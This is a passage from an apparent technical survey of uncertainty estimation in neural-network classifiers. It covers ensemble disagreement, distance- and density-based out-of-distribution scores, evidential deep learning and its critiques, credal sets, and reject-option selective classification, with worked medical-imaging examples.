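$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}$$

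Here $\mu_k$ and $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ are the mean and variance, across the models, of the probability of class $k$. The formula comes from approximating the entropy near the mean by a quadratic function, and the classes' contributions add up to roughly the mutual information. Toure and Stephens measure the mutual information in nats, which use the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Dividing by the average matters for rare classes, because a probability that is always close to zero cannot vary much. Suppose half of the models give a common class a probability of 0.4 and half give it 0.6. The variance is 0.01 and the contribution is 0.01 nats. If half give a rare, severe grade of disease 0.025 and half give it 0.095, the variance is only 0.0012, but the average is 0.06 and the contribution is again about 0.01 nats. With the variance alone, the severe grade would add only about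 one eighth as much to the score as the common class.

Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 retinal photographs in four grades, from 0 (healthy) to 3 (most severe), where grades 2 and 3 need treatment. They trained a network on part of this collection and tested the method on 7,948 other images from it. They compared two kinds of error on grade 3 images. When the network classified the image as healthy, an error that could lead the patient to lose their sight, the mutual information was 0.024 nats. When it classified the image as grade 2, which would still have led to treatment, the figure was 0.027 nats. A threshold on total mutual information could not have separated these errors, but the contributions by class differed. In the dangerous error, most of the disagreement concerned grade 2, so some of the sampled networks indicated disease that needs treatment. In the milder error, the healthy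 grade contributed more.

A hospital can use this by referring images with a large contribution from either of the grades that need treatment. When the network graded 80% of images itself, it called 30.2% of the treatable cases among them safe, compared with 33.9% when mutual information chose the referrals. Averaged over all referral rates, the reduction in this error rate was 34.7%. These results are evidence that the score helps choose referrals, but a network that misses three in ten treatable cases is still a poor screening tool.

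The result also depends on how one obtains the models. The figures above come from variational inference, but with Monte Carlo dropout the same score barely beat mutual information, at 0.419 against 0.425 on the averaged error measure. A more elaborate score, which measures how much probability shifts between a safe and a dangerous grade from one model to another, did far better at 0.197. Dropout distorts the estimates for rare grades, where the quadratic approximation is least accurate.

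### Members that are wrong together

All these methods can miss an error that every model makes. The members of an ensemble usually share their training data, architecture and loss, so they tend to learn the same shortcuts. For example, five networks may all rely on cloudy patches to recognise pneumonia, and all classify a new disease as pneumonia. The mutual information is then close to zero.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructed a case in which the members of an ensemble come to agree while epistemic uncertainty stays high. A hidden coin flip determines the labels in one region, with 10% noise, but has no effect in the region that supplies all the observed data. Someone who knew the result of the flip could predict labels in the first region with 90% accuracy. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many versions of this problem, each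 with a new coin flip, so the best they could learn was to answer 50:50. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because better training made all the members give the same 50:50 answer.

This is the (0.5, 0.5) row of the table above, where the decomposition classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although most of it here was epistemic. More data from the observed region would not have helped, just as training a network on more summer landings would not prepare it for snow.

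Ordinary classifiers are trained once on one dataset, so the members of an ensemble need not converge like this. Young analysed this situation using linear models with more weights than training examples. Far from the data, the models' disagreement depended on the size of their random starting weights, and doubling those weights quadrupled the variance. Neither case matches a deep network exactly, and Young expects real ensembles to fall between them. In both cases, though, the amount of disagreement reflects the training procedure and is a poor measure of what the data left undetermined.

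*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process connected data, such as measurements from a road network. In classification, the mutual information, a measure of disagreement among ensemble members, rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum, and members kept agreeing on shifted data even as their errors grew.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the theory predicts, but they were also individually less certain about the shifted images. Among images on which the members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same whether the images were familiar or shifted. An engineer who already knew how unsure a typical member was would therefore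 have learned little from the disagreement. But the shifted images still belonged to classes in the training data, so the study does not show what happens with a class the models were never trained on, such as a new disease.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a possible reason. For a simplified type of network that predicts numbers, they proved that the variance among ensemble members measures the expected change in the prediction if the model were larger. This is useful to know, but it is different from how little information the data provide about the input.

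### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. The larger the groups, the less their averaged predictions differed, even on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. Averages over larger groups vary less, just as two large opinion polls usually give closer results than two small ones. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because it averages over many internal parts. The predictions of the members of an ensemble of wide networks would then differ very little.

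In Kirsch's experiments with handwritten digits, mutual information fell as networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also fell on pictures of clothing, but the ranking of inputs stayed reliable, and the ensembles became slightly better at telling clothing from digits. An engineer who replaces a small network with a larger one and keeps the old threshold could therefore accept unfamiliar inputs that the old system rejected. The ranking may not always be reliable, since Kirsch cites other researchers who found that detection became significantly worse with wider networks on CIFAR-10.

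Less disagreement could also mean that larger models simply know more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separated the two possibilities in language models, which predict the next piece of a text. They split a model's avoidable error into a part that averaging over an ensemble removes, which shows up as disagreement, and a part that all members share. Disagreement fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

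$$\text{disagreement} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08 \text{ to } 0.20$$

so a model ten times larger disagrees 17% to 37% less. The shared error fell faster. In one family whose members differed only in their random seeds, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 31% and shared error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of what the models get wrong, even as it shrinks. This is more encouraging than Kirsch's result, although it depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, and nobody knows whether image classifiers follow the same pattern.

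More training data does not eliminate epistemic uncertainty either. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods still report appreciable epistemic uncertainty on large image and text datasets. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that these estimates are too low because they capture only part of the uncertainty.

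Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows why one should compare the models' predictions and not their weights. An overparametrised network has more weights than it needs, so many settings compute the same function. Take a single ReLU unit that outputs $\max(0, x)$. Two units can share its work:

$$\max(0, x) = 0.3\,\max(0, x) + 0.7\,\max(0, x)$$

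Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 would work equally well, and no amount of data can determine which is right. Rügamer proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, uncertainty about the weights can persist however much data is added, even as disagreement between predictions vanishes. In his experiments with up to 16,384 examples, the predictions converged on the correct function while the spread of the weights stayed constant. This uncertainty is harmless to someone who needs only the classification. In Young's case, by contrast, the predictions agree but the missing knowledge matters. Rügamer's proof assumes that the network can represent the correct function and has enough data to find it, so it does not guarantee anything about inputs outside the training data.

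### When the extra computing is worth paying for

An ensemble of five networks is usually better than one of its members, but the buyer could spend the same money on one larger network. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four standard ResNets with a single wider one on CIFAR-10. The two performed almost equally well and improved on the same images. If a classifier will be used only on its known classes under slightly different conditions, a larger network with temperature scaling may be enough. Ensembles may be a better choice at very large sizes, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensembles of language models become more competitive with a single model of the same total size as that size grows.

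How much a delay matters depends on the use. Leibig and colleagues needed about 200 milliseconds per image for Monte Carlo dropout, which makes no difference to a screening clinic, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time. In the Tempe crash, when the software first classified the woman's bicycle correctly, the car had only about 6 metres more than its braking distance left. Modern hardware is faster, and a car with enough processors can run all the ensemble members at once, but this requires extra hardware and power for every frame.

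Extra models are most worthwhile when errors have serious consequences, a person or backup system can take over the uncertain cases, and disagreement between the models reveals errors that softmax confidence misses. An engineer can check the last condition before training a full ensemble by training a second network and running both on labelled images from a new source, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. If the two networks make the same confident mistakes on those images, adding three more of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the money would be better spent on images from more hospitals.

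## Estimating uncertainty with a single model

A car's camera system or a portable ultrasound scanner may lack the time or memory to run several networks on every image. Some methods instead estimate uncertainty with one pass through a single network. Some of these measure how unusual an input is for an already trained network. Others change the training so that unusual inputs are easier to recognise, or so that the network outputs an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. These methods can rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar fairly well, but the size of the estimate usually depends on choices the engineer made.

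### Scoring how unusual an input looks

The softmax formula discards the overall level of the logits. In the earlier X-ray example, logits of (1, 4, 0) and (−9, −6, −10) both gave pneumonia a confidence of 0.936. The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps the level:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The exponentials for the first X-ray add up to 58.3, so its energy is −4.07. The second X-ray has an energy of 5.93. Higher energy means a more unusual input, so any threshold between these values would flag only the second X-ray.

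The energy score needs no retraining and almost no computation, but ordinary training does not control the overall level of the logits, which the score depends on. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax outputs, so adding 10 to every logit of an image leaves the loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 10. Familiar images do tend to have lower energy, because training raises the logit of the correct class, but nothing in the loss requires this. The score can also fail far from the training data. In the earlier two-class network with logits $(2a, 0)$, the energy is −2.1 at $a = 1$, among the training examples, and −20 at $a = 10$, far from any of them, so the score ranks the distant input as more familiar.

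Other scores use the network's features, which are the activations of the layer just before the logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the common choice, the Mahalanobis distance. The engineer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the features vary around those averages. The score for a new input with features $f(x)$ is its squared distance from the nearest class average:

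$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose a network has two features that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the pneumonia cases centre on (0, 0). An X-ray at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4. An X-ray at (0, 2) is half as far from the centre in straight-line distance, but its squared distance is 4/0.25 = 16.

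This formula assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud. The nearest-neighbour score avoids the assumption. The engineer stores the features of the training examples, usually scaled to length 1, and measures how far the new input is from the $k$-th nearest of them:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

With $k = 3$, an X-ray whose nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a score of 0.3. If the distances are 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2, the score is 1.2, so one similar example alone does not make an input look familiar. Virani and colleagues searched the same kind of neighbourhood but compared the neighbours' labels with the prediction, while this score uses only distance.

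The stored examples can take up more memory than an ensemble. A million images with 2,048 features each fill about 8 gigabytes, while five copies of ResNet-50, a common network that produces 2,048 features per image, fill about half a gigabyte. Engineers can store a random sample instead.

Both distances also use every feature, although only a few may separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the directions that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds.

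### Feature collapse

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', because training had never required the network to tell them apart. By Mahalanobis distance, a random dog photograph looked more unusual than a random photograph of a familiar class only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

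This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network gives clearly different inputs nearly the same features. The network could give the new lung disease in the earlier example nearly the same features as pneumonia, since both cause the same cloudy patches, and no score based on those features could then detect it. Some training techniques add to the problem. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that center loss, a training term that pulls the features of each class towards one point, makes out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect.

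Two methods, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), try to prevent collapse by training the network to preserve distances. Both rely on residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, so that the output is $h(x) = x + g(x)$. A technique called spectral normalisation limits the size of the layer's weights, so that the corrections for two inputs can differ by at most $c$ times the distance between the inputs. If $c$ is below 1, then

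$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $c = 0.5$, two X-rays at a distance of 1 are still at least 0.5 apart after one layer. After ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum falls to $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. A distance that small would be a collapse for most practical purposes.

SNGP replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. In the simplest case, with one training example and no noise, the variance at distance $d$ is

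$$v(d) = 1 - e^{-d^2}$$

The variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. SNGP lowers the network's confidence where the variance is high. Far from all the data, an exact Gaussian process of this kind also returns the logits to zero, which gives every class the same probability. SNGP uses an approximation because the exact calculation is too slow for large datasets.

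DDU keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, the engineer fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and calculates how dense the training data are around a new input:

$$q(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(f(x);\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of the training examples in class $c$. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax outputs indicates aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a network has one feature, with healthy lungs centred on 0 and pneumonia on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. For an X-ray at 1, the softmax outputs are 0.5 and 0.5 and the density is 0.24, so the X-ray is ambiguous but resembles the training data. At 8, the network is 99.9999% confident of pneumonia, but the density is about 0.000000003, so an engineer using DDU would disregard that confidence.

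Researchers disagree about how much preserving distances contributes. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU in the top tier of methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Manchingal and Cuzzolin cite a 2021 study by Postels and colleagues, which found that forcing networks to preserve distances does not effectively improve either detection or calibration. But in *GEM-FI*, Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) found that removing spectral normalisation from a more elaborate system trained on CIFAR-10 made its epistemic estimate much worse at detecting photographs of house numbers. The detection score fell from 92.6 to 78.6 out of 100. Accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 92.1%, and detection by ordinary confidence improved slightly.

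A deeper difficulty is that the layers preserve distances between images as measured by their pixel values. Moving an X-ray ten pixels to the side changes almost every value but not the diagnosis, while a small tumour may change only a few hundred values. Preserving these distances stops a network from discarding the tumour entirely, but does not make the tumour stand out from harmless variation.

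Uncertainty scores from distance and density methods are also hard to interpret on their own. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, describes them as unbounded or lacking theoretical justification, but says they at least rank predictions coherently. A density of 0.000000003 shows that an X-ray is very unusual, but does not give the probability that the diagnosis is wrong.

### Turning evidence into uncertainty

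A network can also learn to output its uncertainty directly. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed the best-known method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018).

A doctor with no prior opinion who sees 27 similar X-rays, all of which turn out to show pneumonia, has good reason to expect pneumonia in the next one. For each class, an evidential network outputs a non-negative number, the evidence $e_k$, which can be read like the doctor's count of 27. The network learns to compute these numbers from the image, just as an ordinary network learns to compute logits, and does not actually count cases.

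The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. This makes the output a second-order prediction, because it expresses doubt about the probabilities themselves. With $K$ classes, the calculation is

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty.

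| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Class probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| (27, 0, 0) | (28, 1, 1) | 28/30, 1/30, 1/30 | 3/30 = 0.1 |
| (9, 9, 9) | (10, 10, 10) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/30 = 0.1 |

With no evidence, the distribution treats every list of probabilities as equally likely, and the uncertainty is at its maximum. Evidence of 27 for one class gives that class a probability of 28/30 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.1. Evidence of 9 for every class gives equal probabilities again, but with low uncertainty, which would suit a blurred X-ray of a familiar kind. An ordinary softmax layer would give the same output for (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9).

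*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely the formula follows Bayesian statistics. A statistician who starts with the parameters (1, 1, 1) and observes 27 cases of the first class arrives at exactly (28, 1, 1). The network, however, computes its 27 with a trained function instead of counting observations of this one kind of case.

Training minimises the expected prediction error under the Dirichlet distribution plus a regulariser, a penalty that pulls the distribution's parameters towards (1, 1, 1). The engineer chooses the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. *Don't Collapse Your Features* describes a version of this penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero on examples that the network misclassifies.

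### Why the loss does not determine the uncertainty

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that this kind of training cannot teach a network how uncertain it ought to be. Labels are samples from the true class probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from enough labels. But no dataset contains samples from a correct distribution over probabilities, because the true probabilities for any given input are fixed.

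The squared-error loss that Sensoy and colleagues used shows what happens instead. Averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, it is

$$\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum depends only on the predicted probabilities, while the second shrinks as the total $S$ grows. Take a fair coin and a network that correctly predicts 0.5 for each side. Its loss is 0.667 when $S$ is 2, 0.524 when $S$ is 20, and 0.500 when $S$ is 2,000. Higher evidence always lowers the loss, whether the training data hold ten tosses or ten million. Bengs and colleagues proved this for a broad class of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy. Without a penalty, the prediction with the lowest loss is always completely certain.

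The penalty prevents this, but its weight largely determines the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and found the prediction that minimised the penalised loss. The table gives the uncertainty of that prediction in bits, on a scale from 0 to about 10.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
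| 1 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

In the lower three rows, more data reduce the uncertainty, as they should. But 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 give the same 6.5 bits as 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10, so a reader who sees only that value cannot tell how much data it is based on. In practice, the weight varies widely between datasets. It was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet for the evidential networks in *probly* (2026).

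*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) proposed a standard for the right amount of epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 training sets of the same size from a known distribution, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the networks' predictions as the target. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this target, especially where there were no training data, and changing the weight of the penalty did not remove the difference. Jürgens and colleagues compare the penalty to an uncertainty budget, because its weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples and training only determines how that total is distributed among them.

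The standard also has a weakness, since networks that all make the same mistake show no spread. Jürgens and colleagues present it only as what to expect from comparable networks trained on different samples, not as the true epistemic uncertainty. They also report that *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a follow-up paper by Bengs and colleagues, showed that existing second-order losses lack the property that makes cross-entropy suitable for learning probabilities, namely that the true answer gives the lowest expected loss.

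### Replies and repairs

Some users of evidential learning accept the objection but keep the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies it to clicks on ranked results, treats it as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Early stopping and a penalty on certainty keep the distribution from shrinking to a point. Jürgens and colleagues agree that ranking inputs by their uncertainty scores can be useful. They think this probably explains why evidential networks do well at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, where only the order of the scores matters.

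Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, go further and interpret evidential networks as energy-based detectors that work despite poor uncertainty quantification. The connection is easy to derive for versions of the method that set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. In these, $S$ is the sum of the exponentials, so

$$u = \frac{K}{S} = K e^{E(x)}$$

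and the uncertainty ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. Evidential training may still improve the ranking, because its loss depends on the level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves free.

An evidential network has a single setting of the weights, so it cannot represent uncertainty about which weights are right. Liu and colleagues defend the method by arguing that $u$ instead measures distributional uncertainty, meaning the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for a given input. They accept that $u$ does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. In their experiments, $u$ rose and fell with two established measures of that spread, while the disagreement of an ensemble followed a different pattern. This agreement is weak support because all three measures are roughly proportional to $1/S$ when $S$ is large. Under the reinterpretation, $u$ also no longer measures the network's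 lack of knowledge, which was what made the method attractive for safety.

Other researchers have changed the method itself. Liu and colleagues replace the fixed $K$ in the uncertainty formula with a number that moves towards a chosen constant as evidence accumulates. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory for reasoning with incomplete knowledge.

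GEM-FI, the system of Mohammed and colleagues, combines evidential learning with several of the ideas above. It fits a density model to the training features and reduces the evidence where the density is low. A small added network computes an energy from the features, and another uses this energy and the features to compute a gate between 0 and 1 for each class. The system multiplies each class probability by its gate and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, gates of 0.2 and 0.8 turn probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) into (0.69, 0.31). Equal gates leave the probabilities unchanged, so the gates can lower confidence only by treating the classes differently. The system also replaces an ensemble with several evidential output layers that share the same network, and a training term shifts weight away from output layers whose predictions are too sensitive to small changes in the logits.

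GEM-FI detected unfamiliar images better than earlier evidential networks on small benchmarks, but only GEM-FI was trained with synthetic outliers, which may explain a good part of the gain. When Mohammed and colleagues added only the terms that control sensitivity, the epistemic score for detecting house numbers fell from 90.6 to 75.0. It rose to 94.9 once they added the energy loss, which uses the outliers. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a higher energy for inputs further from the training data. GEM-FI also keeps the penalty that pulls the evidence towards (1, 1, ..., 1), so its uncertainty figures still depend on a weight the engineer chooses.

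### Networks that return sets of probabilities

Manchingal and Cuzzolin prefer credal sets, which give each class a range of probabilities. A random-set network produces such ranges by assigning probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. Suppose that it divides the probability for an X-ray as follows:

- 0.5 to pneumonia alone
- 0.3 to the group of pneumonia and tuberculosis
- 0.2 to the group of all three classes

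The 0.5 certainly belongs to pneumonia and the rest might, so the probability of pneumonia lies between 0.5 and 1. The probability of tuberculosis lies between 0 and 0.5, and that of a healthy lung between 0 and 0.2. A network with no knowledge would assign everything to the group of all three classes, and each range would run from 0 to 1. To compare the network with other classifiers, researchers can split each amount equally among the classes in its group. In this example, the resulting pignistic probabilities are 0.72 for pneumonia, 0.22 for tuberculosis and 0.07 for a healthy lung.

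The number of groups grows very fast with the number of classes, from 7 for three classes to 1,023 for ten. The network in Manchingal's thesis therefore uses only the single classes and a selection of larger groups. The thesis also covers credal networks, which directly output a lower and an upper probability for each class, and ensembles of these networks.

Manchingal reports that the random-set network was more robust than traditional networks and better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Its ranges were mostly narrow on CIFAR-10 photographs. On images of house numbers and scenery, their width varied more and depended less on the confidence score, so the width may contain information that confidence does not. In another test, the network's uncertainty about a handwritten 3 was low when the digit was rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and high beyond that. But this test measured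 the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which form a single distribution, so it does not show that the ranges are useful.

Random-set networks learn from the same labels as any other classifier. For an X-ray with the label "pneumonia", the training target gives full belief to every group that contains pneumonia and none to the others, which corresponds to a range of zero width. No training example shows how wide the range should be for an unfamiliar input. Bengs and colleagues' objection to evidential learning therefore probably applies here too, although their proofs concern distributions rather than sets.

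### Unusual, uncertain or wrong

Li and colleagues object to using a trained classifier to detect out-of-distribution inputs at all. They argue that feature-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features and logit-based scores measure whether its class is unclear, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

In their experiments, logit scores were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing unfamiliar images from the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. A network is rightly unsure which label to give such photographs, even though they come from the same source as the training data. Networks were also as sure about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

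Modelling the density of the familiar data, as DDU does, may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A model centred far to the left of all the data would fit the familiar inputs very poorly, but it would separate the two groups as well as possible because it would rate inputs as more unusual the further right they lie. The best detector depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which engineers usually do not know in advance.

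For the same reason, adding a class for "anything else" has limited value. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks with more varied training data do better because they learn more features. On difficult images, however, even the largest network that Li and colleagues tested had more than 5% error that no score based on its features could remove.

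Even a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would not tell a hospital which diagnoses are wrong. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the network correctly classifies 950 of the first 1,000 X-rays from it. The detector flags all 1,000, including the 950 correct ones, because they come from a new distribution. It flags none of the network's errors on X-rays from the old scanner. But when a disease is missing from the list of classes, every answer is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar input also detects the error.

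Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide whether they want a network to cope with a change in its inputs or to detect it, because training for one can harm the other. When they trained a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones, fell by more than 10%. A hospital that trained its network this way might catch more unknown diseases but make more mistakes on images from a new scanner.

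## Deciding when the classifier should decline to answer

To act on an uncertainty estimate, an engineer needs a rule for when the classifier should decline to answer. In the broadest comparisons, applying a confidence threshold to an ordinary network or an ensemble has worked about as well as training a network specially to decline. Engineers can also attach a statistical guarantee to such a threshold, but the guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble the cases used to set the threshold.

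### Weighing errors against referrals

Chao K. Chow wrote about reject options for machines that read characters in 1957, and in 1970 he derived the best rule for a classifier that knows the true class probabilities. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$R = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x) + a\,(1 - g(x))\,]$$

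Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, $\ell$ is the loss from that answer when the correct class is $y$, and $a$ is the loss from declining. The selection function $g(x)$ is 1 when the classifier answers and 0 when it declines.

Suppose that a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 100, a correct one has a loss of 0, and referring the X-ray to a radiologist has a loss of 5. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss from answering is $100(1-p)$. This is less than 5 only when $p$ is above 0.95, so the classifier should answer above 0.95 and decline below it. The pneumonia prediction with a confidence of 0.936 would go to the radiologist, because the expected loss from answering would be 6.4.

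The calculation needs calibrated probabilities. If predictions at 0.96 confidence are right only 90% of the time, the classifier will answer these cases at an average cost of 10, twice the cost of referring them. An underconfident network will refer cases it should answer. If its predictions at 0.94 are right 98% of the time, referring each case costs 5, while answering would cost 2 on average. Temperature scaling can correct both errors on familiar data, but the classifier will still answer when it makes a confident prediction about an unknown disease.

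Errors often differ in severity. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia has a loss of 100, a false alarm 10, and a referral 5. If the probability of pneumonia is 0.08, the expected loss is 8 for the answer "healthy" and 9.2 for the answer "pneumonia", so referral has the lowest loss. If the probability is 0.6, the answer "pneumonia" has an expected loss of only 4. The classifier should therefore refer a patient who is 92% likely to be healthy and answer for one who is 60% likely to be ill, whereas a single confidence threshold between 60% and 92% would make it do the opposite.

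In many uses, nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake or of declining to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a driving system that hands control back to the driver. In such cases, engineers usually set either the share of cases the classifier must answer or the error rate they will tolerate.

### Coverage and selective risk

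Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. On $n$ test cases, they are

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \hat r = \frac{\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}$$

where $\ell$ is now 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

A classifier that makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases has an error rate of 5%. If it declines 1,000 cases that contain 300 of those errors, it makes 200 errors in the remaining 9,000. Its coverage is then 90%, and its selective risk falls from 5% to 2.2%. With the costs above, the total cost falls from 50,000 to 25,000, including 5,000 for referrals. The radiologist also has to read 700 X-rays that the classifier would have classified correctly.

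Declining 1,000 cases at random would have left about 450 errors and an unchanged error rate of 5%. A perfect ranking would have put all 500 errors among the declined cases. An uncertainty estimate is more useful the closer it comes to this ranking. Researchers plot selective risk against coverage to compare estimates at every threshold.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a bank scoring loan applications might choose coverage to match how many applications its staff can review. If its experts can review 1,000 applications out of 10,000, the bank sets coverage at 90% and accepts the resulting error rate. It can instead fix the error rate and work out how many experts it needs.

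Once the bank has fixed the coverage, calibration no longer affects which cases the classifier declines, because that depends only on their order. A badly overconfident network can still rank the cases very well. A network that gave every case in the example above a confidence of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its ranking would be useless because no threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers.

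### A threshold on a finished network

The simplest design leaves the trained network alone and declines whenever some score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Softmax confidence is the usual score. Another is the Gini score, which uses all the class probabilities:

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The X-ray with outputs of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 has a Gini score of 0.12, while an even split among three classes scores 0.67. The classifier declines to answer when the score is too high. It can also use disagreement within an ensemble or a distance in feature space instead of the Gini score.

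The engineer should set the threshold on data that the network did not train on. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, used training images of CIFAR-10 to choose a softmax threshold for 75% coverage, and the network then answered only 64% of the test images, since it was less confident about images it had not seen. To correct this, the engineer sorts the scores of fresh images and places the threshold so that the chosen share lies above it. This requires no labels. With $n$ images, the true coverage lies within

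$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the target with probability $1-\delta$. For 5,000 images and a probability of 95%, the margin is 1.9 percentage points.

### Training a network to decline

Another design gives the network an extra output for "don't know". The training data contain no examples of this class, so the loss has to make the output useful. Deep Gamblers, a method from 2019, treats classification as a bet. The network divides its stake among the classes and may hold some back:

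$$L = -\ln\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{don't know}}}{o}\right)$$

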